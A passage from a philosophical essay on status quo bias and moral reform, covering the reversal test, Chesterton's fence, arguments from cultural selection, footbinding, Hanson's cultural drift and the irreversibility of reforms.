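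The rationale for the reversal test is that a parameter, meaning any quantity that can be higher or lower, is unlikely to be at a local optimum unless something put it there. A local optimum is a value from which a small step either way makes things worse. On a graph of how good the consequences are at each value of the parameter, the local optima are the peaks. A graph over a wide range usually has only a few peaks, and nearly every other point lies on a slope, where a small step uphill would be an improvement.

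Someone can oppose a change and still pass the test. The political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that parents should not use genetic enhancement to control their children's traits, and Bostrom and Ord think his view may pass because he seems to want parents to have less control than they have now. They are more critical of a report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed doubts about much longer lifespans and said it would not favour shorter ones either, but did not explain why the present length should be about right.

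### Four ways to meet the challenge

Bostrom and Ord discuss four explanations that a defender of the present value might give. The first is evolutionary adaptation. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably near its best value, since people with worse ratios would have left fewer descendants. The argument is weaker for intelligence, for four reasons. Modern life makes different demands, food is now plentiful enough to feed a larger brain, evolution may never have found the best combination of genes, and evolution favours reproduction, which is not the same as a good life. Some people similarly defend old moral norms on the grounds that societies with bad norms tended to fail or to copy better ones, but the same four doubts apply.

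A defender of the status quo can also accept that a different value would be better but argue that changing to it would cost too much. The United States might do better with metric units, but the expense of converting could outweigh the gain. Because the cost is paid once and the benefit continues, this defence works best when the benefit is small. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would mean redesigning clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious gain. Many moral reforms, such as the abolition of slavery, have high transition costs but large permanent benefits.

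A third defence is that a change in either direction might be disastrous, even if the present value is probably not the best. Bostrom and Ord reply that change may also bring unexpected gains, so uncertainty favours keeping things as they are only if the expected losses are greater. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could easily have pictured the dangers, but could hardly have foreseen music, literature and humour.

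Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, is less sure that the tribe would have gained. He grants that its members would have lived longer but sees no good reason to think they would have been happier, since the evidence suggests that people living uncomplicated lives in pre-industrial groups are at least as happy as people in industrial societies. If he is right, the example gives much weaker support for taking risks with intelligence.

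The last defence is person-affecting ethics, the view that people should benefit those who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone decides, and have no general reason to bring happier people into existence. On this view, the fact that a future population would be more intelligent is no reason to create it. Bostrom and Ord reply that hardly anyone would think it harmless to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint. If becoming slightly less intelligent is bad for an existing person, becoming slightly more intelligent should be good for them, unless they are already at the ideal level.

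This defence gives even less support to existing moral rules. A large reform affects who meets whom and which children are born, so many of the people it benefits in the distant future would not otherwise have existed. Ignoring them weakens the case for change in both directions, but it does not explain why either change would harm people alive now.

Sometimes there is a better explanation than any of these four. Bostrom and Ord note that if people start out equal, any change to one person's position creates inequality. People in a country that gives each adult one vote can therefore explain why it would be wrong to give women either more or fewer votes than men.

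### The poisoned water

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, mainly to deal with transition costs and person-affecting ethics. Suppose a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the loss. Surely people should take it. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then add more of the chemical to the water to keep their intelligence at its present level.

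Almost everyone would say no. But letting the poison disappear leads to the same result as using the therapy when the water was never poisoned. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the first result is good, the second should be good too. The example separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Since people judge the outcome all things considered, their answer already accounts for transition costs and risk.

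In the second half of the story, keeping intelligence at its present level means poisoning people, which many believe is wrong even to prevent a harmful change. They could approve of the therapy and refuse to pour the poison without having any view about whether higher intelligence is good. Bostrom and Ord recognize that the two scenarios may differ morally in ways other than their consequences, and they restrict the test to consequences. But it is hard to be sure that revulsion at poisoning a reservoir is only a judgment about consequences.

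### The age of criminal responsibility

Many moral rules include a number, such as the age of criminal responsibility, below which the law does not hold a child criminally liable. Otherwise similar countries set this age several years apart. Suppose it is twelve in some country and campaigners want to raise it to fourteen. An opponent objects that some thirteen-year-olds commit terrible crimes and their victims deserve a trial.

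To apply the reversal test, the campaigners ask whether the age should be ten instead. If the opponent agrees, he passes, because he consistently believes that children should face trial earlier, and the argument can move on to his evidence. If he says that ten would also be a mistake, because ten-year-olds cannot follow a trial, he has to explain why the right age is near twelve. He might have a good explanation, such as evidence that children's understanding of court proceedings improves sharply at about that age. If all he can say is that twelve has always been the age, the campaigners have reason to suspect status quo bias.

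The campaigners have not shown, however, that fourteen is better. The reversal test gives a reason to doubt that twelve is the best age, but no reason to prefer a higher age to a lower one. The opponent can also ask why the campaigners chose fourteen rather than thirteen or fifteen.

He might also appeal to his own uncertainty. Suppose he thinks the best age is equally likely to be anywhere from eight to sixteen, and that the law is better the closer it is to the best age. Then there is only a one in eight chance that the best age is within six months of twelve. But raising the age to thirteen would be an improvement only if the best age is above twelve and a half, which is 44 percent likely. Lowering it to eleven is also 44 percent likely to be an improvement. He can therefore be almost certain that twelve is not the best age and still reasonably oppose both changes. This is a version of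 the argument from risk.

But this defence depends on his range being centred on the present age. If he thought the best age was somewhere between ten and eighteen, raising it to thirteen would have a 69 percent chance of being an improvement. The test should therefore lead him to ask how he arrived at his range. In the water experiment, students who read the same facts disagreed about the best allocation, depending on what the last commissioner had done. The opponent may have built his range around twelve in the same way. He could check by writing down what he thinks children can understand and control at each age before he considers the law.

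Bostrom and Ord point out that the reversal test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. It would not be very surprising if the best age lay between ten and fourteen. A best age within a month of twelve would be more surprising, but moving the age by a month would hardly be worth the trouble of retraining police and courts.

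As with other reforms, the best age may depend on the rules around it. An opponent could say that fourteen would be right only once the country had services for violent thirteen-year-olds, but then he should support creating those services.

Finally, the reversal test covers only consequences. Someone who thinks the law should punish all and only those who deserve it will not care whether a different age of criminal responsibility would reduce crime. The campaigners can still ask her why children should begin to deserve punishment at twelve. If she replies that children mature at different rates and the law needs a single line, they can ask why she draws it at twelve.

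### Yes-or-no reforms

Bostrom and Ord say that the test applies in principle to any proposal to change a continuous parameter, but many of the great moral reforms were choices between two options. A country either lets people own slaves or does not, and it either recognizes same-sex marriage or does not. The mathematical rationale for the test is that the present value of a parameter with hundreds of possible values is unlikely to be the best one. This rationale disappears when there are only two options, because the existing one could easily be at least as good as the other.

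Turning a yes-or-no question into a question of degree does not always make the reversal test useful. If the scale is the number of crimes that carry the death penalty, a supporter of capital punishment who wants neither more nor fewer crimes on the list has to explain why the current number is right. But an abolitionist who thinks that executions violate a right to life does not regard halving the number as half of what she wants. The test also has a problem at the ends of a scale, where the best value often lies. A country with no slavery cannot have less of it, so people there who oppose introducing it have no opposite change to consider.

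A question like the neutral version of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's works better. People can imagine that their country has neither rule yet and ask which they would choose. For boxing, they could imagine a country that has never had the sport, where a promoter asks permission to sell tickets to fights in which the aim is to knock the opponent unconscious. Someone who would refuse permission there but opposes a ban where boxing already exists should be able to explain the difference.

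Someone who favors the status quo may well have an explanation. In a country that has boxing, thousands of people have built their lives around the sport, and a ban would take that away from them. A neutral comparison can miss losses of this kind. In blind tastings, cola drinkers preferred the new recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in the 1980s, but once they knew which was which, the old one outsold it by three to one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as a striking case of status quo bias, but it could equally show that drinkers valued something the blind tastings left out.

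### Who has to explain what

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord should modify their description of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. Clarke also argues that the burden can be met in a way they do not recognize, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

The burden should be applied with care, because a biased belief can be true. If the opponent in the example above defends twelve only out of habit, twelve may still be the best age. People also sometimes judge correctly without being able to say why, as most speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule. A society that abandoned every rule its defenders could not explain would make many mistakes. But Bostrom and Ord claim only that failure to explain is a reason to suspect bias. In terms of p, failing the test is a reason to give less weight to the defender's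 confidence, though it should not by itself decide the matter.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) raises a more hostile objection in *If and Then*. According to Clarke, Nordmann compares Bostrom and Ord's use of the burden of proof to the tactics of creationists, who claim that their view is as well supported as evolution because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. Clarke thinks the comparison fails because creationists want equal treatment for two theories despite overwhelming evidence for one of them, and there is no such evidence for opposing enhancement. His reply seems right about enhancement, but whether it applies to a moral rule depends on the rule. The case against slavery is about as strong as a moral case can be, so people who reject slavery do not have to treat the question as open because a defender asks them to start again from nothing.

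Nordmann also complains that Bostrom and Ord neglect approaches to ethics concerned with neither consequences nor constraints. Someone might oppose genetic enhancement because she thinks wanting to design a child is a bad attitude for a parent, however the child turns out. She is not predicting bad consequences, so the reversal test does not apply to her view. It does apply if she also claims that designed children will be unhappy, as people who object on principle often do.

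The double reversal test has had less influence than the simple one. Nordmann and Christian Weidemann both criticized it, and Clarke found no philosopher who had applied it in print. It is also less suited to moral rules, because the second step is seldom shocking. Suppose pollution slowed children's development by a year, so a country raised the age of criminal responsibility from twelve to thirteen, and the pollution then cleared. Proposing to lower the age again would not be shocking in the way that proposing to poison a reservoir is.

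### Valuing what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a form of conservatism that Bostrom and Ord's four replies do not address. He held that people have reason to keep a valuable thing because it exists and is valuable, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. Many people feel this way about an old tree, a language or a friend, and someone willing to trade each friend for a slightly more amusing one would misunderstand friendship.

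If Cohen is right, a person can reject change in both directions without claiming that the present value was special before it became the status quo. Nebel (2015) takes up this idea in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* and argues that a preference for the status quo can be rational. This conflicts less with Bostrom and Ord than it seems to, since they define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference and can accept that some preferences for existing things are appropriate. But their test cannot tell appropriate preferences from biased ones, because someone who loves an old thing for good reason may give the same answers as someone who merely clings to it.

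One way to separate them is to ask what they value. A West German town that had to move to make way for a mine chose, from scores of plans, a layout much like its old winding one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser present this as an example of status quo bias. Cohen's view does not clearly justify the choice, since the old streets were going to disappear anyway and the new ones would be copies. It justifies the choice better if the townspeople valued a way of living together that the old layout made possible and that could survive the move.

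Cohen's view is a reason to be careful about changing moral rules when the practices they govern contain something good. Banning boxing would destroy clubs and traditions that people cherish, and a fair estimate of the harm of a mistaken ban should include that loss even if some new sport would eventually be as good. The view gives no reason to keep a practice with nothing valuable in it, and little reason to keep the number twelve in a criminal code, since hardly anyone is attached to it. It is also no guide to how much an existing good is worth compared with a wrong that comes with it. Slave societies had music, manners and architecture that some people sincerely valued, but these clearly did not justify keeping slaves for another year.

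### A bias toward the new

Bostrom and Ord recognize that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias towards novelty. The reversal test will not detect that bias, because it applies only to people who reject change in both directions. A campaigner who uncritically embraces every new idea will always favour a change in one direction, so the test will never flag them.

The same mathematics supports a mirror image of the test. If a step in either direction from a value would be an improvement, that value is a local minimum, and local minima are as rare as local maxima. Someone who welcomes any change should therefore have to explain why the present value is worse than its neighbours on both sides. Few people favour two opposite reforms at once, so this test will seldom detect a bias towards change. A better check is to suppose that the proposed rule has been in force for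 a century and that somebody now proposes the present one as a bold reform. A campaigner who finds the second proposal exciting too may care more about change than about either rule.

The experiments described above mostly found a preference for the old, but their participants were students, customers and people answering online surveys. Legislators and activists, by contrast, chose work that consists of changing things, and they get little credit for leaving a sound rule alone. Ritov and Baron mention a study in which people in positions of responsibility, for whom doing nothing can look like neglect, showed the reverse of omission bias. Jamison and colleagues likewise found that readers expected slightly more regret after harmful inaction than after harmful action, the opposite of what they had predicted from earlier research on regret.

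So the public can underestimate p while the people drafting the law overestimate it. Averaging the two groups' estimates would be a poor remedy, since nobody knows how large either bias is. It would be more useful for defenders of a rule to say whether they would adopt it today if they did not have it, and for reformers to say what evidence would convince them that the old rule had been right.

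## Chesterton's fence and the presumption in favour of old rules

Chesterton's fence is the principle that a society should not remove a rule until it understands the rule's purpose. Reformers therefore have to work out why a rule exists before they remove it. Similarly, under the reversal test, defenders of an old rule have to explain why it should stay as it is.

The English writer G. K. Chesterton introduced the fence in "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in his 1929 book *The Thing*. He imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence or gate across a road because he does not see the use of it. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy it once he does see its use. Chesterton reasons that somebody put the fence up because they thought it would be good for somebody, so a person who finds it completely pointless has probably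 overlooked something.

Chesterton was defending the family. He thought people were drifting out of family life without asking what it was for. His own answer was that parents look after children out of affection, which costs nothing, while a state that took over the job would have to pay one harassed person to look after a hundred. He also thought the home lets more people run something to their own liking than politics or business does, because there are more parents than politicians or heads of big companies. He admitted that the family needed considerable correction, but the domestic troubles he mentions include a grandmother who talks nonsense and a foolish uncle, and he has little patience with Nora, the wife who walks out in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. A wife who wants to leave may have noticed effects of a household's rules that its defenders have missed.

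### Inquiry, presumption and veto

People use Chesterton's fence to support three different principles. The first is a duty to find out why a rule exists before changing it. The second is a presumption that an old rule has a good purpose, even if nobody has found it yet. The third is a veto on removing any rule whose purpose nobody understands.

Chesterton's essay contains both a duty to inquire and a veto. He says that a reformer who investigates may conclude that a rule's purposes were bad, have become bad, or are no longer served by the rule. He thinks Joan of Arc was especially justified in not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them. But his intelligent reformer also vetoes the other reformer's change, saying "I certainly won't let you clear it away". The popular version, "Don't ever take a fence down" until you know why it was put up, is also a veto. According to the Society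 of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*, that wording comes from a 1945 notebook in which John F. Kennedy ascribed it to Chesterton. Muehlenberg (2022), in *On Chesterton's Fence*, adds a presumption in favour of old rules, saying that long-standing moral codes and institutions "have arisen for good reason".

Fulfilling the duty to inquire usually does little harm. If historians need a year to discover why a country bans Sunday trading, the delay prolongs any harm the ban does by at most a year, and it makes the country less likely to keep a bad rule or repeal a good one. The duty is hard to defend only when the harm is enormous and the rule's purpose is already plain, as with slavery.

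A veto can do far more harm, because sometimes nobody can find out why a rule was made. Buchanan and Powell mention the biblical bans on planting two kinds of crop in one field and on wearing cloth of mixed fibres. If historians could never establish the reason for the first ban, farmers who accepted the veto could never plant beans among their maize. A veto also gives the most protection to the rules whose origins have been most thoroughly forgotten, which is hard to justify.

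The presumption in favour of old rules is a claim about evidence. If it is correct, a rule's age alone should lower p, the probability that reforming the rule is right.

Researchers in artificial intelligence later built a formal model of a similar inference. A robot that learns by maximizing a reward takes no account of anything its designers forgot to include, and they easily forget things that people have already arranged to their liking. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed an algorithm that infers people's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. In simple test environments, it could infer both what the robot should avoid disturbing and how people wanted things organized. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet.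 If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been avoiding it, so the robot should too. If people didn't care which way they went and chose at random, the chance of ten in a row missing the carpet would be less than one in a thousand.

The inference holds only if people were doing what they wanted. If the carpet belongs to a master who beats servants for stepping on it, its condition reflects his wishes, not theirs. The same doubt applies to moral rules that burden people who had no say in them.

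### The argument from cultural selection

Chesterton assumes that somebody had a reason for the fence. Many moral rules had no author, or had authors whose reasons have nothing to do with what the rule does now. A stronger argument for old rules works without an author. It has three premises:

1. Norms that have lasted a long time have survived a process of selection, in which societies with worse norms failed or copied better ones.
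2. Norms that survive this process benefit the groups that follow them.
3. Norms that benefit the group are morally sound.

If all three are true, a norm's long survival is a good reason to keep it, even if nobody can say what it does.

Edmund Burke defended something like this presumption in favour of old rules in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. He distrusted the private reasoning of individuals and preferred what many generations had accumulated. Feser suggests in *Hayek on Tradition* that the economist Friedrich Hayek, largely inspired by Burke, developed this view most fully, explaining the accumulation as a kind of natural selection. As the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2013) summarizes Hayek's view, civilization required people to adopt abstract rules for trading with strangers, even though these rules frustrate instincts suited to small tribes.

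Michael Oakeshott instead defended tradition by emphasizing the practical knowledge that people gain by taking part in an activity and cannot fully write down. This knowledge is a reason to distrust a reformer's plan even if the theory of cultural selection is false. But knowing how to run a practice is no evidence that the practice is right, since experienced slave overseers also had much practical knowledge.

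*The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, gives a good example of a custom that works even if its followers can't explain why. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains chemicals that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids to stand for days before baking them. Someone trying to save labour could find that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and that nobody falls ill soon after eating. But the remaining cyanide causes harm over years, and few people would trace the illness to the missing steps. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the processing customs, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent centuries later.

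A girl who asked what the extra days were for would probably hear only that this is how people do it. A reformer who asked people for their reasons would therefore learn nothing useful, and might wrongly conclude that the custom was pointless. Studying the custom's effects would help more. Henrich makes a similar claim about social institutions. Church Life Journal's *The Medieval Sources of the West's Peculiar Psychology and Particular Prosperity* quotes his statement that there is no evidence that people designed the institutions he discusses, or even understand what they do.

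Manioc is an unusually favourable case, though. Everybody agrees that cyanide poisoning is bad, so nobody disputes what counts as success. The families who do the work also eat the bread, so the custom protects the people who keep it. But many moral norms burden one group and benefit another.

### How harmful norms survive

Buchanan and Powell call people who use evolutionary theory to support conservative conclusions "evoconservatives", and they reject each step of the selection argument. Their main reply lists ways a harmful norm can last for centuries.

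Some norms are left over from conditions that no longer exist. Herders in lawless country may have had to protect their animals by gaining a reputation for answering insults with violence. Herders were the main settlers of the American South, where people are still more likely than Northerners to respond violently to an insult. Bans on same-sex relations may have raised birth rates in small, vulnerable societies such as that of the biblical Israelites, but few societies are now so vulnerable.

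Other norms survive because they serve an elite. The criminal justice systems of many former colonies began as ways to protect the colonial rulers and their allies from everyone else. After independence, new elites often kept these systems because they served them just as well. People at the bottom may come to believe in such norms too, since challenging them is dangerous and seldom succeeds. Some norms persist, as duelling did, even though they benefit nobody, because anyone who abandons them alone suffers for it.

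Copying can also spread bad customs. People tend to imitate what is common and what prestigious people do, which usually serves them well but can also lead them to follow a celebrity who opposes childhood vaccination. They also mistake useless or harmful customs for successful ones when causes are hard to trace, as they are with disease. That difficulty kept the Tukanoans from knowing why their method worked, and it could also preserve a worthless remedy.

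Finally, a norm can be entrenched, meaning that so many other customs depend on it that changing it would be very disruptive. Norms tied to a group's identity are often entrenched.

The third premise fails because a norm can help a group and still be wrong. Buchanan and Powell think that hostility to outsiders often protected groups from attack, competition and disease, but that does not make it right to persecute a minority. Hayek would have agreed that survival proves nothing about morality. Darwinian Conservatism quotes him comparing traditions with cockroaches, which have also lasted a long time without acquiring moral value. He also accepted that people could use reason to reject traditional morals, cautiously and piecemeal. In a passage quoted in *More Fatal Conceits*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he expected substantial changes to traditional sexual morality because new factual knowledge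 had removed some of its foundation.

Buchanan and Powell conclude from this that a norm's persistence is not even prima facie evidence that it does any good. Their list doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose a society adopts 50 useful norms and 50 harmful ones, and that 30 of the useful ones and 15 of the harmful ones last five hundred years. Two thirds of the survivors are useful, so a norm's age raises the probability that it is useful from a half to two thirds. Age would be no evidence of usefulness only if harmful norms lasted at least as well as useful ones. The list shows that some harmful norms last, but not whether they last as well as useful ones.

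But the average matters less when we know something about the particular norm. If a norm burdens people who had no power to change it and benefits the people who enforce it, its age should count for very little, because harmful norms of that type probably survive about as well as useful ones. A custom like manioc processing, which people keep up even though the work falls on them and nobody else visibly benefits, deserves much more benefit of the doubt.

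### Webs and houses of cards

Conservatives also argue that moral norms are so tightly connected that removing one may unravel the rest. Buchanan and Powell reply that this conflicts with the argument from selection. Selection improves a system by keeping small changes that help. If every small change disrupted everything else, almost every change would do harm, and the system could never adapt. Adaptation therefore requires what the biologist Richard Lewontin called quasi-independence, which means that one trait can be altered without wrecking others. So if a society's norms have adapted to its circumstances, it must be possible to change some of them without disrupting the rest.

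Adaptable systems tend to consist of modules, whose parts depend much more on each other than on anything outside the module. These systems also tend to have spare capacity, so that if one part stops doing a job, another can take over. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's models of cultural evolution similarly suggest that a group can get its members to follow almost any norm, including one that replaces a widely accepted norm, by punishing violations effectively.

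Buchanan and Powell's argument that society is not a seamless web is a good reason not to treat every reform as a threat to civilization. It is less helpful for judging a particular reform, because many norms may still depend on the one being changed. Their own explanation of why some bad norms last relies on this kind of entrenchment. They also acknowledge that a society may be able to drop one norm safely only if it enforces another, and may not learn this until too late. Duelling, for example, may have helped to replace blood feuds between families. If a country had ended duelling before its courts could deal with insults and injuries, the feuds might have returned. Reformers could still have ended duelling, but they would have needed to know that it helped to prevent feuds.

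### Footbinding

Footbinding is a hard case for anyone who treats a practice's long survival as evidence in its favour. The political scientist Gerry Mackie reports in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that it lasted about a thousand years in China and ended in a single generation. Buchanan and Powell, who rely on his research, say that it began among wealthy elites as a way for men to be confident that their wives' children were theirs. It then spread to the rest of the population, where false beliefs, including some about its health benefits, helped to sustain it.

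Once nearly everyone followed the custom, it no longer gave any girl an advantage. The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes the same point about female genital cutting, which does not make any woman a more attractive match if virtually all women have undergone it. But a girl whose parents refused would still be at a disadvantage in a society where unmarried women had grim prospects.

Suppose foot-binding does a girl 10 units of harm, and failing to marry would do her 40. If a share s of families would accept a bride with natural feet, and a girl's chance of marrying equals that share, leaving her feet unbound does her an expected 40(1 − s) units of harm. Parents who care only about their daughter will stop binding when this is below 10, which requires s to be above 0.75. If s is close to zero, every family binds, although every family would be better off if they all stopped. Persuading a single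 couple that binding is cruel will achieve nothing, because they may already know that and still bind so that their daughter can marry.

Mackie emphasizes the associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In the calculation, the pledge raises s to almost 1 within the association. A few hundred families can do this if their children can marry each other, so the reformers did not have to persuade three quarters of China first.

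The history of footbinding counts against presuming that old rules serve a good purpose, but it supports the duty to inquire before changing them. A Chinese conservative in 1850 could have pointed to the practice's centuries of survival, its near-universal acceptance in many places and the support of respectable mothers. But the practice crippled girls for no good purpose, and Chinese marriage did not collapse when it ended. Inquiry was still useful, because reformers who understood the marriage market could free girls from footbinding without making them unmarriageable.

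Footbinding's original purpose was to control women for the benefit of rich men, which is a reason to condemn it. It persisted for a different reason, the fear of being unmarriageable, and reformers needed to address that fear. Chesterton tells reformers to learn how an institution arose, but its history may explain little about why people still comply.

Learning a rule's purpose can also count against the rule in other ways. The biblical ban on simmering a young goat in its mother's milk may have kept Israelites out of a rival Canaanite ritual, according to Buchanan and Powell. That rivalry is over, so it can no longer justify the rule. But observant Jews keep the rule for other reasons, such as faith and a shared identity, so the loss of its first purpose does not settle whether they should continue.

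### The stigma on unmarried mothers

Buchanan and Powell offer the stigma on unmarried mothers as a borderline case. This case is more favourable to conservatives, because the stigma may prevent harms that nobody sees.

Suppose that in some town 20 women have children outside marriage. Each suffers 40 units of harm from raising a child without support, and another 100 from the stigma. If the stigma disappeared, more women would have children outside marriage, but each would suffer only the 40 units from lack of support.

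| Women deterred by the stigma | Hardship for each lone mother | Total harm with the stigma | Total harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 40 | 2,800 | 2,400 |
| 60 | 20 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

In the top row, abolishing the stigma would do more harm than keeping it, even though everyone in town can see the 20 women it makes miserable and nobody can point to the 60 it deters. Chesterton warned about hidden effects like this. But in the middle row, where the stigma deters 40 women instead of 60, abolishing it would be better. Conservatives who presume that the norm is useful and reformers who presume that it isn't are both guessing how many women it deters.

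Neighbouring towns may differ in how harshly they treat unmarried mothers, which would give some evidence about that number, and people can also try relaxing a norm on a small scale first. The bottom row suggests that the town could instead reduce the hardship. If it supported unmarried mothers well enough to halve their hardship, the stigma would do more harm than good even if it deterred just as many women. Someone who knows the stigma's purpose can look for a kinder way to achieve it.

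The calculation also leaves out considerations that may matter more than the totals. The stigma works by making an example of some women to frighten others, which many people think is wrong even when it reduces suffering. It often falls on the children, who have done nothing wrong, and much less on the fathers. Once a defender explains exactly how the norm works, fewer people may support it.

### Replies to Buchanan and Powell

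Most of the philosophers who have answered Buchanan and Powell are not defending old rules. Sterelny also rejects the evoconservative argument, but he thinks they beg the question against people who believe that obligations arise from particular relationships and communities. Such people may accept that a norm favouring insiders helped the group to survive, yet deny that its exclusiveness is a defect. This is a fair criticism of Buchanan and Powell's reply to the third premise, because that reply assumes a broadly liberal standard. It does not affect the case of footbinding, where the victims were insiders, the daughters of the people who practised it.

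In their review of Buchanan and Powell, the philosophers Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly argue that the book dismisses cultural evolution too quickly. The campaigners who abolished slavery in Britain depended on norms and informal institutions that had accumulated over a very long time, even if abolition may look like the sudden triumph of a moral argument. Deliberate reasoning is also part of cultural evolution, because it produces new norms that selection then filters. Brownstein and Kelly also worry that the economic and social forces behind recent moral progress have weakened families and local communities. They cite a study of about 1.5 million people in 166 countries which found that strong social relationships were virtually necessary for being very happy. If they are right, reformers who think mainly about freedom and equality may overlook a benefit of older ways of life. That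 is a reason to look for such benefits before a reform, though it does not show that any particular old rule provides them.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer thinks Buchanan and Powell concede too much to conservatives. They argue that people include outsiders more readily when life is safe and prosperous. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, replies that this view makes inclusion unrealistic in poor and violent places, where people need it most. He would rely less on widening people's sympathies and more on reducing their disgust at other groups, and on institutions that produce cooperation whatever people feel. His objection concerns whether reforms are feasible. An old rule may be hard to change because life is dangerous, even if the rule contains no wisdom.

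Four years later, Sauer's *Moral Teleology* went further and argued that cultural evolution tends to produce moral improvement, because the filters through which each generation passes on its norms favour better ones. If so, selection is as much a reason to trust successful recent reforms as to trust old rules. A contributor to Liberty Matters' debate *Policy AND or VERSUS Polity Conservatism* argues similarly that if selection vindicates a nation's established character, it should vindicate its existing policies too. Hayek's followers cannot easily trust the evolution that produced private property but not the evolution that produced the welfare state, unless they have some reason to think that selection used to work and has stopped working.

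Some of Hayek's defenders think the evidence has moved in his favour. Perote-Peña (2025), in *F. A. Hayek’s Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, calls his theory of institutions almost prophetic in view of later findings in biology, psychology and anthropology. Such findings could support the claim that selection shapes institutions, but they could not show that the resulting institutions are morally sound, which Hayek himself did not believe.

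### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson offers a reason to think that selection has stopped working, a problem he calls cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says a culture needs enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its environment and in itself, just as a driver must steer well enough for the speed and the bends to stay on the road.

Hanson thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that had gone wrong. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single dominant elite culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms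 for reasons that have little to do with survival. Businesses still try many methods and abandon the bad ones, but norms that people cannot easily vary on their own no longer face that test. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, he bases this partly on the claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

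If Hanson is right, the selection argument applies to old norms but not to recent ones, which answers the question that Hayek's followers could not. His most persuasive evidence is the fall in birth rates. He projects that population and innovation will eventually decline, while insular and fertile groups such as the Amish, whose numbers have been doubling every twenty years, take over. His other suggested symptoms, including mental illness, excessive regulation and overspending on education, are much weaker evidence, because each has many possible causes and people disagree about whether some are problems. He presents the account as plausible rather than proven.

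Even if modern norms are drifting, the old ones would not necessarily work better. Hanson himself says that the environment has changed very fast, so the old norms were selected under conditions that have largely gone. A norm that served a farming village may not suit a city with contraception, pensions and paid work for women. Selection was also not very discriminating in the past. Footbinding survived for most of a millennium when, on Hanson's account, selection was strong, presumably because it did not weaken China enough for selection to remove it.

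Hanson argues that even people who do not care whether their norms are adaptive have to care about survival if they want their descendants to achieve anything, because groups with maladaptive norms eventually disappear. This is a serious point about extreme cases, since a culture with no children can carry on its values for long only by converting other people's children. It is much weaker for the many reforms that have little effect on whether a society survives.

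In *More Fatal Conceits*, Hanson concludes that the usual styles of rational analysis have been inadequate for changing morals while keeping cultures adaptive. But his suggestions for restoring cultural selection include dividing the world into insular groups and reviving poverty, war and disease, and he acknowledges that the harm would be severe. Someone who thinks that harm is too great is making a moral judgment about how much adaptiveness is worth.

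## Which error is harder to undo

Caution makes most sense when a mistake would be permanent. In the decision model, the confidence a society needs before it reforms depends on how long each error would last and how much permanent harm it would leave. In many moral disputes, each side claims that the other side's error is the irreversible one. They often mean different things by "irreversible", because a society can reverse a law without restoring the custom behind it, and can restore both without repairing the harm people suffered in the meantime.

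### The law, the custom and the harm

Suppose a country bans caning in schools. A later parliament that thinks the ban was a mistake can repeal it with one vote. But by then teachers may have trained without the cane and parents may have stopped accepting it, so hardly any school brings it back. No law can undo the harm already done, whether that was the beatings earlier pupils received, if caning was wrong, or the school years later pupils lost to disorder, if the ban was the mistake.

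How easily a society can reverse a law depends mostly on its procedures. A majority can repeal an ordinary statute, while reversing an amendment to the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Customs depend on conscience and on what people expect of each other, which legislatures can influence but not control. Whether anyone can repair a harm depends on what the victims lost. A state that wrongly seized a house can return it with rent for the missing years. It can pay a wrongly imprisoned man his lost wages, but it cannot return the years he spent in prison.

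### The cautious claim

Cautious people often say that a society can always make a reform later but can never rebuild a norm once it has broken it. The worry about rebuilding is justified for norms that people follow only because they expect others to. Imagine an unattended farm stall where customers put money in a box. Ten in every hundred customers never pay, and the other ninety pay as long as they believe at least sixty do. The practice can continue for decades. Then the farmer lets everyone take food for free one summer, and in the autumn people guess that only about forty are paying, so the ninety stop too. Putting the payment sign back up does not help, because nobody has a reason to start paying first. The farmer would have to hire someone to watch the stall until customers trusted each other to pay again.

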